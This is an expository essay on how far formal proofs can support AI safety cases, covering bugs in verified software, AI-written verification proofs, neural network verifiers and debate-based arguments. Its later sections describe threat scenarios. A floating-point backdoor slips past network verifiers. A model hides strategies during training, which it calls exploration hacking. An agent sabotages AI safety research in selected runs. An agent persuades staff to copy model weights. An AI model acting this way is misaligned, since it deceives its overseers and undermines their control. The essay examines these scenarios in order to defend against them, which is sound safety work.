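Yang, Chen and colleagues tested it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs with only one correct result, compiles each with several compilers, and runs all the versions. If their results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 202 in LLVM and 79 in GCC, the two most widely used open-source compilers.

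They found a few bugs in CompCert too. Some were in the front end, which turned C into a simpler language before the verified part began. Others came from the mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a 16-bit limit on a number in one of the processor's instructions. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers too large to fit, and the proof did not rule them out because they were valid in the model.

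CompCert's developers responded by verifying more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six years of processor time and found no wrong-code errors, which was true of no other compiler they tested. CompCert optimises less than the other compilers, so it has fewer opportunities for error. But the team found errors in the optimising stages of every other compiler and none in CompCert's, which the proof covered.

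### Bugs in verified distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). These systems keep data consistent across several servers even when messages arrive late or a machine fails, which requires protocols that are easy to get wrong.

The team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Some crashed servers or gave clients wrong answers. Eleven were in the shim, a thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. The proofs assumed, for instance, that data would pass through the shim unchanged. Three bugs were in specifications, and two were in the verification tools, where a fault could let an incorrect program pass as verified.

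All 16 bugs were in a small part of the trusted base, mostly in the shim, where verified code met unverified code. The team built a testing toolkit for those places that could detect 13 of the 16 automatically. Reviewers can therefore reasonably ask a developer who presents a verified system in a safety case for both the proof and tests of the shim.

### An attack on a proved Wi-Fi handshake

When a device joins a Wi-Fi network protected by WPA2, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a new encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017), by Vanhoef and Piessens, still broke the encryption, with an attack known as KRACK.

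After receiving the third message, the device sends the fourth and then installs the key. Radio messages often get lost, so if the fourth does not arrive, the access point sends the third again. A nearby attacker can block the fourth message, so that the device receives the third again and reinstalls the same key. Each installation resets a counter that is supposed to give every packet a different number.

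That reset is harmful because the encryption uses the key and the counter to generate a stream of bits, k, and adds it to the message bit by bit (an operation written ⊕). If the counter repeats, so does k. An attacker who records two encrypted messages, p₁ ⊕ k and p₂ ⊕ k, can add them together, which cancels k and leaves p₁ ⊕ p₂. Anyone who knows or can guess the first message can then read the second.

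The attacker never learns the key or impersonates anyone, so both proved properties still hold. The 2005 proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but not when a device should install it. The researchers wrote the proof by hand, but a proof checker would not have exposed this gap, because the reasoning contained no errors.

### More recent cases

In April 2026 a programmer fuzzed a verified Lean implementation of zlib, a widely used compression library, by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashed. The implementation's central theorem was that decompressing compressed data gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that the fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. John Regehr (2026), who co-wrote the Csmith study, remarked on how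 closely this resembled testing CompCert some 15 years earlier.

The proof checker itself can be at fault. Mereja's *AI machine-checks Fermat’s Last Theorem after 11 days in Lean* mentions that in the summer of 2026 a bug in Lean's kernel briefly let through a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about sequences of whole numbers. Disagreement between independent kernels can expose such bugs, according to a presentation by Lean (2026).

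Bugs in libraries sold as verified can be hard to interpret, because these libraries often include parts that nobody has verified. In February 2026 the security consultancy Symbolic Software published five vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026) says that Cryspen blocked the consultancy's account and closed its proposed fixes. Cryspen published a reply about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Bugs in such a library do not necessarily mean that a proof failed, but they do count against describing the library as verified.

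| System | Fault | Where it lay |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 on some Intel processors | Programs could read protected memory | Model of the machine |
| CompCert | Wrong code from the front end | Code outside the proof |
| CompCert | Numbers too large for the instruction | Model of the machine |
| Three distributed systems | 11 bugs in handling the network and disk | Unverified shim |
| Three distributed systems | 3 bugs in what the designers had asked for | Specification |
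| Three distributed systems | 2 bugs in the verification tools | Proof checking |
| WPA2 handshake | Devices installed the same key twice | Specification and model |
| zlib in Lean | Buffer overflow | Runtime |
| Lean | False disproof accepted | Proof checker |

Every fault in this table was in the trusted base by definition, so that pattern is not evidence that proofs work. The studies do show how many faults there were and how hard they were to find. The results for CompCert are encouraging, because testers soon stopped finding bugs. The distributed systems did worse, although testers found no faults in their protocols.

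The table also suggests that a reviewer should look first at the boundary between the verified part and something else, such as a processor, a network or a runtime. Most of the rows concern that boundary, and only two concern the checking of proofs.

### The falling cost of a proof

Verifying a million-line program at the rate of the seL4 project would take about 2,300 person-years, an effort nobody would consider for most software.

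*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) argued that AI would change this. Language models make things up, but the proof checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI system prove its code correct than have people review it. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes a compiler proof that took about 96 hours with AI, compared with months by hand.

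Metz's *Cyber Defence* describes start-ups that are now building on the idea, such as &Truth, whose co-founder Clark Barrett hopes to do for software what AI has done for open conjectures. Metz also points out that software is messier than mathematics, because somebody first has to write down how an application should behave, and designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people use it.

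### From fuzz tests to proofs

The largest project so far avoided much of that difficulty by reusing tests that programmers had already written. In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), verification had previously required years of expert effort, which made it impractical for most real projects.

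The libraries are all part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously fuzzes open-source software. To take part, a library needs at least one entry point, a short piece of code that accepts a string of bytes and passes it to the library, for example as an image to decode. The fuzzer tries millions of strings, but it can never try every possible one, because the number of possible inputs of up to 64 MB has more than 150 million digits.

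Claude turned these tests into specifications. A fuzzer checks that the program does not crash on the inputs it tries, while the specification requires that it not crash on any input up to the size limit. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as the program exiting normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code, such as that a length is never negative). Claude then wrote a proof for each of 239 entry points, and Rocq checked the proofs.

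The proofs concern compiled programs for RISC-V, an open processor design, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They total 180 million lines (Smith, 2026, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*), though length matters little when no human has to write or read them. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that a program of 18,000 instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or roughly 33 per instruction. seL4 needed only 23 lines of proof for each line of C, which usually compiles to several instructions.

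A proof attempt fails if the program has a bug, and Claude found hundreds of bugs this way that years of fuzzing had missed. It fixed them and proved the corrected versions. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several of the bugs. In one decompression routine, a counter could drop below zero and make the program write outside its memory. A bug in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, which a fuzzer would be very unlikely to try. Another bug depended on the order in which a program used its files. The article also lists a buffer overflow in libexpat, a popular XML parsing library, and a logic error that let users bypass a restriction on loading files.

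In two cases, the team's proofs covered more than crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib meets the published standard for the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard interpreter, behaves. To check the description itself, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both interpreters. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs, and the remaining mismatches, up to about 850, were all known edge cases.

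### The limits of the 239 proofs

Anthropic states the main limits itself. The theorems cover single-threaded programs with all their libraries built in, running on a modelled RISC-V processor with a modelled version of Linux. They do not cover errors caused by threads interfering with each other, or faults in real hardware. Most servers have x86 or ARM processors and run many threads, so the theorems rarely cover the program a company actually runs. The proofs are still good reason to trust the source code more, but on an x86 server the compiler has to be trusted without proof.

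The property is also weak, as prohibitions usually are. If Claude had fixed a bug by making a library reject all input, the proof would still have succeeded. Ordinary tests can catch this, and a maintainer should run them before accepting a fix. Each theorem also covers only the functions that its entry point calls, in the order it calls them, so none of the 239 covers a fault in a function that no fuzz test reaches.

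Proving a weak property that nobody disputes still has advantages. No one had to specify what each of the 123 libraries should do, and memory errors are among the most common ways attackers take over a machine. For a safety case, "this program has no memory errors on any input up to 64 MB" is a much better claim than "this program is secure", because a reviewer can tell exactly what it excludes.

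### AI systems that look for the remaining bugs

Attackers can use AI too, and the trusted base is an obvious target. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) reports tests of how well Claude finds logic bugs, in which software breaks one of its own rules without necessarily crashing. The paper explains that these rules are usually implicit, which makes violations harder than usual to find.

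The team took 21 known bugs, gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix, and counted a bug as found if the model produced an input on which the old and corrected versions behaved differently. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for four methods:

| Method | Found from the code alone | Found when also told the rule |
|---|---|---|
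| Reviewing the code as an agent | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
| Attempting an informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution, which explores paths through a program algebraically | 0 | 2 confirmed |

Some of these successes may come from memory. When the team asked about the bugs without showing any code, Claude Opus 5 and later models recalled between eight and all ten of the bugs disclosed by the end of 2024. But memory does not easily explain the difference between the two columns. Writing down the rule roughly doubled the number of bugs the best methods found, so a specification can be valuable even if nobody completes a formal proof.

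The same team then looked for new bugs and found some in software on which other guarantees depend. One was in the Linux verifier for eBPF, which checks eBPF programs before the kernel runs them. Another was in the Rust compiler, which anyone relying on proofs about Rust source code has to trust. The team also found a flaw in Caliptra, a component built into chips to ensure they run only approved firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware. The flaw could have let unapproved firmware run.

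These finds are a reason to re-examine old safety cases. A trusted component that nobody had broken by 2025 may have remained unbroken only because few people had time to look. A developer can now have an AI system review every unverified part of the trusted base, and the cost is low enough that failing to do so is hard to excuse.

### What such proofs can support in an AI safety case

The safety claims that formal proofs can realistically support are about the computers that an AI model runs on. If a safety case claims that an agent cannot leave its sandbox, a verified kernel can support the part of that claim about memory and permissions. If it claims that outsiders cannot steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), proofs like those from Anthropic and Theorem can rule out one class of break-in through the libraries that process users' files.

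How far formal verification could go is partly a matter of expert judgement. RAND, an American research institute, surveyed specialists in formal methods for a report published in June 2026. Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026) describes the RAND report's question as whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

A second RAND report, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), proposes a design for data centres that can run AI models while under attack from the most capable states. Engineers would divide the system into strictly separate parts, connect some of them through hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, and verify the protocols the parts use to communicate. RAND says that proven technology is enough to build such a centre today. The centres would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted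 physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for general use.

Those restrictions also make the proofs more believable. If the software is fixed, the running version can remain identical to the verified one, whereas a theorem about last month's software is of little use to a company that changes its servers every day. Software with minimal features also has a shorter specification and fewer boundaries of the kind where Fonseca and colleagues found bugs.

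Another useful claim is that the deployed model is the one evaluators tested, since otherwise the test results may not apply to it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a system that can support this claim. The company serving the model first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the weights without revealing them. It can then produce a cryptographic proof that the model with those weights generated any given reply. Its developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) takes about 17 seconds.

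Producing the proofs takes about 72 times the normal computation per reply. An evaluator could ask for proofs of a random sample of replies instead. Checking one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to the total computation. Suppose the company secretly used another model for 1% of replies, and the evaluator chose which to check only after the company had sent them. The chance that 300 checks would all miss the substitution is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

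FlashProve has a trusted base like any other verified system. Its designers used Lean to prove that a slow reference verifier accepts only what the theorem covers, and the fast verifier meant for daily use agreed with it on every test. But Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol in Lean and the running code match, so someone has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper and the code.

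The Ethereum Foundation presents this kind of doubt well. Its account of verifying SP1, a system that produces cryptographic proofs that a program ran correctly, lists what a reader still has to trust. The list includes the official model of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate the code into Lean, any later processing, and the theorem statements themselves. In a safety case, each item could become a side-claim with its own evidence, such as a record of tests comparing the processor model with a real chip.

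Even with a complete set of such proofs, weights could leave a building in other ways. An employee with permission to copy them can do so even on a verified kernel, and an AI agent might persuade that employee to help. Evidence about those routes has to come from background checks, access rules that require two people, and experiments on how staff respond to persuasion.

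## Proofs about neural networks, their training and their effects

A verified kernel can keep an AI agent inside its sandbox, but it doesn't show what the agent will do there. Researchers have therefore tried to prove properties of the network, its training, and the effects of its actions on the world. A proof about these effects would be the most useful in a safety case, but it would also need the most assumptions.

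### Bounding the output of a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons. In a common design, each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds up the results. It outputs the total if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Engineers call this last step a ReLU.

Suppose x and y are readings from two sensors, each between 0 and 1, and a network with two neurons measures how far they disagree:

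```
a      = ReLU(x − y)
b      = ReLU(y − x)
output = a + b
```

An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Interval arithmetic bounds the output by pushing the whole range of inputs through the network at once. The difference x − y is between −1 and 1, so a is between 0 and 1. The same goes for b, so the output is between 0 and 2. This proves a limit of 2, but not 1.5. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that a is positive only when x is larger than y, and b only when y is larger than x.

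The engineer can tighten the bound by splitting the problem. If x is at least y, b is 0 and the output is x − y, which is at most 1. If y is larger, a is 0 and the output is y − x, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete. Cutting both input ranges in half also works here, because interval arithmetic gives at most 1 on each of the four smaller squares. The leading verifiers alternate between bounding and splitting, a method called branch and bound. Albarghouthi writes in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) that bounding methods can make "stupid mistakes" by overestimating badly, but that they work well in practice.

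Splitting can take a lot of computation. Each neuron is either on or off, so 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, a number with 91 digits. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network break a given limit is NP-complete. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are easy to check, and nobody knows a fast method for any of them, so there is probably no shortcut that always works.

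Turning a logic puzzle into a network shows this. In 3-SAT, the solver chooses which letters are true so that every condition in a list holds. Each condition has a form like "p or not q or r". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the neuron ReLU(q − p − r) outputs 1 when that condition fails and 0 when it holds. The sum of such neurons, one for each condition, is 0 only when the puzzle is solved. A few extra neurons rule out in-between inputs such as 0.5. A verifier that could always determine quickly whether the sum can reach 0 would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

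That applies to the worst case, and many actual problems are easier. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly contest whose problems include 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 verifiers solved all 100 of these problems.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

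In the contest, the organisers give each verifier a network, a property and a time limit. The verifier must prove the property or find an input that breaks it. A right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one costs 150. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Its results on four sets of problems show the range:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
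|---|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance advice for aircraft | 13,000 | The advice suits the positions and speeds of two aircraft | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of up to 1/255 in every pixel | 123 of 200 |
| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | The label survives small changes to chosen pixels | 18 of 18 |

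VGGNet16 is large by the standards of this field, but Llama 4 Maverick, the language model used to test FlashProve, has nearly 3,000 times as many parameters. A bigger obstacle than size is that language models are transformers, whose internal calculations are harder to bound than ReLUs. The transformers in the contest have only two or three layers. Their designers simplified them to make verification easier, and they label only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

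Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. The designers of the set had removed almost every problem for which they could find a counterexample, so a verifier that always answered "safe" would do very well on it. Since ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other sets, its perfect score here is weak evidence that it is reliable.

The aircraft problems are the closest to what a safety case needs. One property from the original study by Katz and colleagues is that the network does not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. This property is clearly relevant to safety, and engineers could write it down because the network has only five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of the aircraft. In that study, some checks took days or never finished. Three verifiers in the 2026 contest settled all 186 problems within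 the limit of about two minutes per problem.

Nobody can formally specify which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The usual substitute is local robustness, the property that all images close to a given image receive the same label. It covers only images close to ones that someone has already labelled, so it does not cover a pedestrian in a new pose. Training a network to make this property easier to prove can also reduce its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. When the property allowed each pixel to change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness levels, one of these networks labelled 57% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could certify 35%. Ordinary networks label well over 90% correctly but have no such guarantee.

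The sentence problems show how a proof might support the filter in front of a language model. The designers took questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and requests for medical advice, and reworded them without changing their meaning. A language model turned each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. For each original sentence, the designers drew the smallest box containing the lists for its rewordings. The verifier then had to prove that a small classifier put every point in the box in the same class. The property held for 418 boxes and failed for 662.

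A failed proof may be harmless, because the point that breaks it may not correspond to any real sentence. A successful proof covers only the small classifier, and the language model that produces the numbers is part of the trusted base. If a user phrases the question in a way nobody generated, the language model might place it outside every box. Tests and judgement are needed to decide whether the boxes contain enough of the ways people actually ask.

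Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 gave at least one incorrect answer or invalid counterexample. The winner gave one, NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94, and Agate gave 955. Agate's developer blames part of its poor showing on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples. Most of these tools do not produce a proof that an independent program could check, as Lean's kernel does, so anyone relying on the answer has to trust the whole verifier, including its numerical shortcuts. The organisers hope eventually to require checkable proofs, and several groups are working on ways to produce them.

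The runner-up, Vibecheck, is a reason to do this soon. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished close behind the winner with no recorded wrong answers. But a good contest record is only test evidence. If a developer used an AI-written verifier to clear an AI model for release, a reviewer could reasonably ask how anyone would detect an error or a deliberate flaw in the verifier. A separately checkable proof would make that possible.

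### When the deployed network rounds differently

Most verifiers try to prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right gives 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

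Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, turned this into an attack. They took a network that recognises handwritten digits and added a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which gives 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in the less precise 32-bit arithmetic. They connected the neuron so that a 0 would make the network give wrong labels. The altered network labelled 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. They tried eight verifiers in ten set-ups, reversing the trigger for the one set-up that itself used 32-bit arithmetic, and the backdoor went undetected in all ten.

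Other versions of the attack are triggered by the order in which the computer adds numbers. One altered network, running on a graphics processor with the PyTorch library, mislabelled nearly every image when it received them one at a time but worked normally when it received ten at once. Every verifier detected this attack. No verifier detected a subtler version, although its trigger never activated in any of the eight computing environments the team tried.

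Running the verifier with more digits does not help, because the deployed network still rounds. According to Szász and colleagues, it would help if the deployed network always performed the same operations in the same order and the verifier followed that order exactly. Most companies do not run their networks this way, since the order can change with the hardware and with how many requests arrive together. Keeping the order constant would be easier in the kind of data centre RAND proposes, where the software is fixed.

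Without an attacker, rounding usually changes the output very little and matters only for inputs close to the limit, but those cases still cause disputes. The organisers of VNN-COMP used to accept counterexamples that broke a property only within a numerical tolerance, so two verifiers could give opposite answers and both be marked right. Under the 2026 rules, a borderline counterexample still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof. Jia and Rinard had warned about the wider problem in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), and wanted verifiers to model the deployed network's arithmetic or developers to use networks whose arithmetic avoids such errors.

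How serious the problem is for a safety case depends on who could have altered the weights. A hidden neuron is a small risk for a company that trained a small network itself and guarded it well. The risk is greater if the weights came from an outside supplier or if an untrusted AI system helped build the network.

### Proofs from an understanding of the mechanism

Interval bounds are computed from a network's arithmetic, without using any understanding of how the network does its job. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's weights produce its behaviour. If researchers understand how a network does its job, they may be able to prove with far less calculation that it does the job well.

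In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross and colleagues trained very small, single-layer transformers to pick the largest number in a list, and tried to prove a minimum accuracy over all possible lists. If the lists contain four numbers from 0 to 63, running the network on all 16.8 million of them is a valid proof and gives the exact accuracy, but with ten numbers there are about 10¹⁸ lists, too many to run.

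A shorter proof uses the network's mechanism, which is roughly to give most of its attention to the largest number and copy that number to the output. The proof can therefore compare the numbers in just 4,096 pairs and work out how much more attention the larger number in each pair receives. If the margin is wide enough to outweigh everything else in the list, the network must answer correctly. The shorter proof gives a minimum accuracy instead of the exact figure because it makes pessimistic assumptions wherever it skips a calculation.

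A proof based on an explanation of how a network works has to assume the worst about the parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out, even if researchers regard them as noise. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which can shift the output by 0.01 in either direction. If their directions are random, they mostly cancel and the typical total is about 0.1, but the proof has to allow for a total of 1. In a deep network, these allowances build up from layer to layer until the guaranteed accuracy is worthless. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle and suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of the typical case, which might well work but would no longer be proofs.

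Researchers have also used the method to test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. A bad explanation makes the guarantee weak but not false, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that proposed the explanation. In 2024, Wu and colleagues applied the method to small networks that had learned a task from abstract algebra.

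This could be valuable in safety cases that rely on interpretability, because a developer's claim to understand a model would come with a number that others could check. So far it has been applied only to tasks with an exact right answer, such as finding the largest number in a list. For a language model, the developer would also need a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

### Proofs about what training rewards

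Researchers can try to prove that a network's training rewards the right behaviour, instead of analysing the finished network. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) build a safety case around such a proof. They call it the first detailed sketch to use theory about training as its central evidence, where earlier ones used test results.

The imagined system is an AI agent that is somewhat better than people at AI research and that its developer uses inside the company. It works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, does what would take people one or two weeks, and returns something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research in ways people cannot spot, for example by faking results.

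The proposed remedy is debate, which Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a human judge rewards the more convincing one. The debaters narrow the argument down to a small point, so the judge does not have to follow all of it. If one system claims that a large program is correct, the other might challenge one function, then one step in that function, until the dispute depends on which version of a library the company has installed, which the judge can look up.

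In early versions of debate, a dishonest debater could break a false claim into so many difficult pieces that neither side could find the faulty one. The opponent could be certain that there was a mistake and still lose for failing to point to it. This serious weakness is called the problem of obfuscated arguments, and it arose on its own in experiments with human debaters.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to remove the advantage. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and a second system, the estimator, only has to give each smaller claim a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If the argument contains a mistake that neither side can locate, the estimator can give low probabilities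 throughout, and the prover loses because it cannot show that any particular one is wrong.

The theorem has two parts. An honest prover can win against any estimator, provided it can find a stable way to break down its claim. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. The proof constructs this estimator by repeatedly playing the prover against itself until the prover can no longer find reliable mistakes in the probabilities.

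A breakdown is stable if small changes to the probabilities of the smaller claims do not change the verdict on the main one. Suppose a claim is true only if 50 independent smaller claims are all true. If each has a probability of 99%, the main claim is more likely true than not, at about 61%, but at 97% each, the figure falls to 22%. Human judges cannot reliably tell 97% from 99%, so nobody should rely on an argument of this form. Under the new rules, such an argument loses even if it is correct, which makes the method less useful but does not lead to false claims being accepted.

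The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong because of a faulty definition of stability. Three of the co-authors found and repaired the error. The safety case sketch relied on this protocol before its proof had been published, so a developer who adopted the sketch immediately would have relied on a theorem that was wrong as stated. Researchers wrote the proof by hand, and a proof checker would have been well suited to catching this kind of error.

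### From the theorem to a trained model

The theorem is about strategies that are available to the debaters. It does not show that a real training run finds them. Buhl and colleagues need several further premises, and they are candid about how well each is supported:

| Premise | Support in the sketch |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can play the best strategies | Proof |
| Training has stopped improving the debaters | Training records and a look at the outputs |
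| The debaters ended up with the best strategies, not merely ones that training could not improve | Weak evidence from theory; no reliable method yet |
| The debate gives nearly the same answers as an exhaustive one in which people judge every branch | Proof |
| The exhaustive debate would give true answers | Theory, and experiments on human judges |
| The answers are stable | None yet |
| The agent stays honest during use | Continued training on the same debates |
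| The agent cannot do serious harm with the few wrong answers that remain | Threat modelling and a calculation |

The third premise is the hardest to support. A model might avoid certain strategies in training so that training does not reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. For example, it might never use a good counterargument that would teach people how to catch it. Its scores would still level off, so its training record would look like that of a model that had learned all it could. Buhl and colleagues think this is the main way training could produce the wrong result, but they describe the belief as mostly a hunch and leave the space for evidence blank.

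They suggest several experiments that might help. In one, developers would freeze the prover and keep training the estimator to beat it. If the prover's results hardly changed, it had probably not been holding back. This would be useful evidence, but it would come from a test that assumes the estimator is not holding back either.

The premise about true answers depends on the human judges. Their random mistakes should average out during training, but debaters would learn to exploit biases that the judges share. Researchers can measure judges' errors in mathematics, where the right answer is known, though people who judge proofs well may be poor judges of research plans. A debater could also use one word in two senses in different parts of an argument, and each part might look correct to a judge who saw only that part. Experiments have found that debate makes judges more accurate when the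 debaters have read a text that the judge has not. They have not found the same benefit when debaters and judges have much the same information, which is closer to the situation in the sketch.

The last premise turns an error rate into a limit on harm. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, at most 1% of them are bad, and effective sabotage would take at least 50 bad actions. The agent could then take at most ten bad actions per run, which is too few. The calculation is sound if the 1% limit applies to each run separately, but if it is an average over many runs, the agent could behave perfectly in four runs and take 50 bad actions in the fifth. Resetting the data centre does not prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to remember earlier runs. It only has to recognise a task worth sabotaging, such as AI safety research. A developer using this argument would need a limit that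 holds for the most sensitive tasks.

Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". Only two of its eight premises rest on proof, and experts would have to judge most of the others. The argument is still useful because it shows which premises lack proof. It also partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that safety cases of this sort justify a system only after it is finished, since this argument determines how the developer trains the system and continues to train it in use.

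### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious proposal is to prove that an AI system's actions will not cause harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out a three-part approach to this. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the actions meet the specification, given the world model. The specification can also limit a probability, such as the chance of harm.

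For example, suppose an AI system controls the heater of a chemical tank that must never exceed 80 degrees. In the world model, the temperature rises by 1 to 2 degrees per minute with the heater on and does not rise with it off. A simple program, which advocates call a gatekeeper, sits between the AI system and the heater and lets the heater run for the next minute only if the tank is at 78 degrees or below. The tank then ends the minute at 80 degrees at most if the heater runs, and gets no hotter if it doesn't. So a tank that starts at or below 80 degrees never exceeds that limit, whatever the AI system requests.

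The main attraction of this approach is that nobody has to analyse the AI system itself. Advocates accept that proofs about the inside of a large transformer are unlikely to be practical. They want the AI system to supply a safety proof with each action it proposes, so that the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

Advocates of formal proof argue that testing is not enough to protect a system from attackers. Tests give good estimates of how often a system fails when people use it much as the testers did, but an attacker looks for inputs that nobody tried. Advocates expect powerful AI systems to become so good at this that they will eventually find and exploit any flaw. Testing cannot show that no flaw exists, but a proof can cover every action open to a given class of attacker. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro went as far as calling provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI"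 in the title of a 2023 paper.

Advocates also value formal proofs because anyone can check them, including a rival company or a foreign government. When an engineer says that a design follows the safety rules, others have to trust that the engineer is competent and honest. Proofs that anyone can check would matter a great deal in an international agreement between countries that distrust each other.

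A weaker argument from some advocates is that if a system is safe, a proof of this must exist, by Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem says that a statement has a proof if it holds in every situation that fits the axioms. The heater might be safe in the actual factory while the axioms also allow a situation in which it is not, perhaps because nobody wrote down that the tank has a lid. In that case no proof exists until someone checks that the lid is there and adds that fact to the axioms.

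### Objections and replies

Critics of guaranteed safe AI have mostly attacked the world model. Their basic objection is that proofs apply to symbols, not physical things. Nobody sells a drone with a proof that it cannot crash, although such a proof would be extremely valuable. Before NASA landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, engineers checked its onboard software with formal tools, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave most of it.

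Advocates reply that engineers manage well with approximate models. Bridges stand for a century because their designers follow rules with generous safety margins, and a proof could at least establish that a design follows the rules. The tank example also uses an approximate model, which predicts a range of temperatures rather than an exact value, and the proof holds for any tank that stays within that range.

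Critics have a good answer to the bridge example, which is that design rules work because designers want the bridge to stand. Someone who wanted it to collapse could probably find where the rules fail to match reality and build in a fatal weakness while satisfying every rule. A hostile AI system that had to prove its designs safe would have a strong incentive to look for such mismatches. Wide ranges protect against numbers that are slightly off, but not against a cause that the model leaves out. If a second chemical in the tank makes it heat by 3 degrees in a minute, the tank can go from 78 to 81 degrees even though the proof is correct.

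A related objection is that the worst dangers are too complicated to model. To prove that a new DNA sequence is harmless, one might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one exceptionally simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

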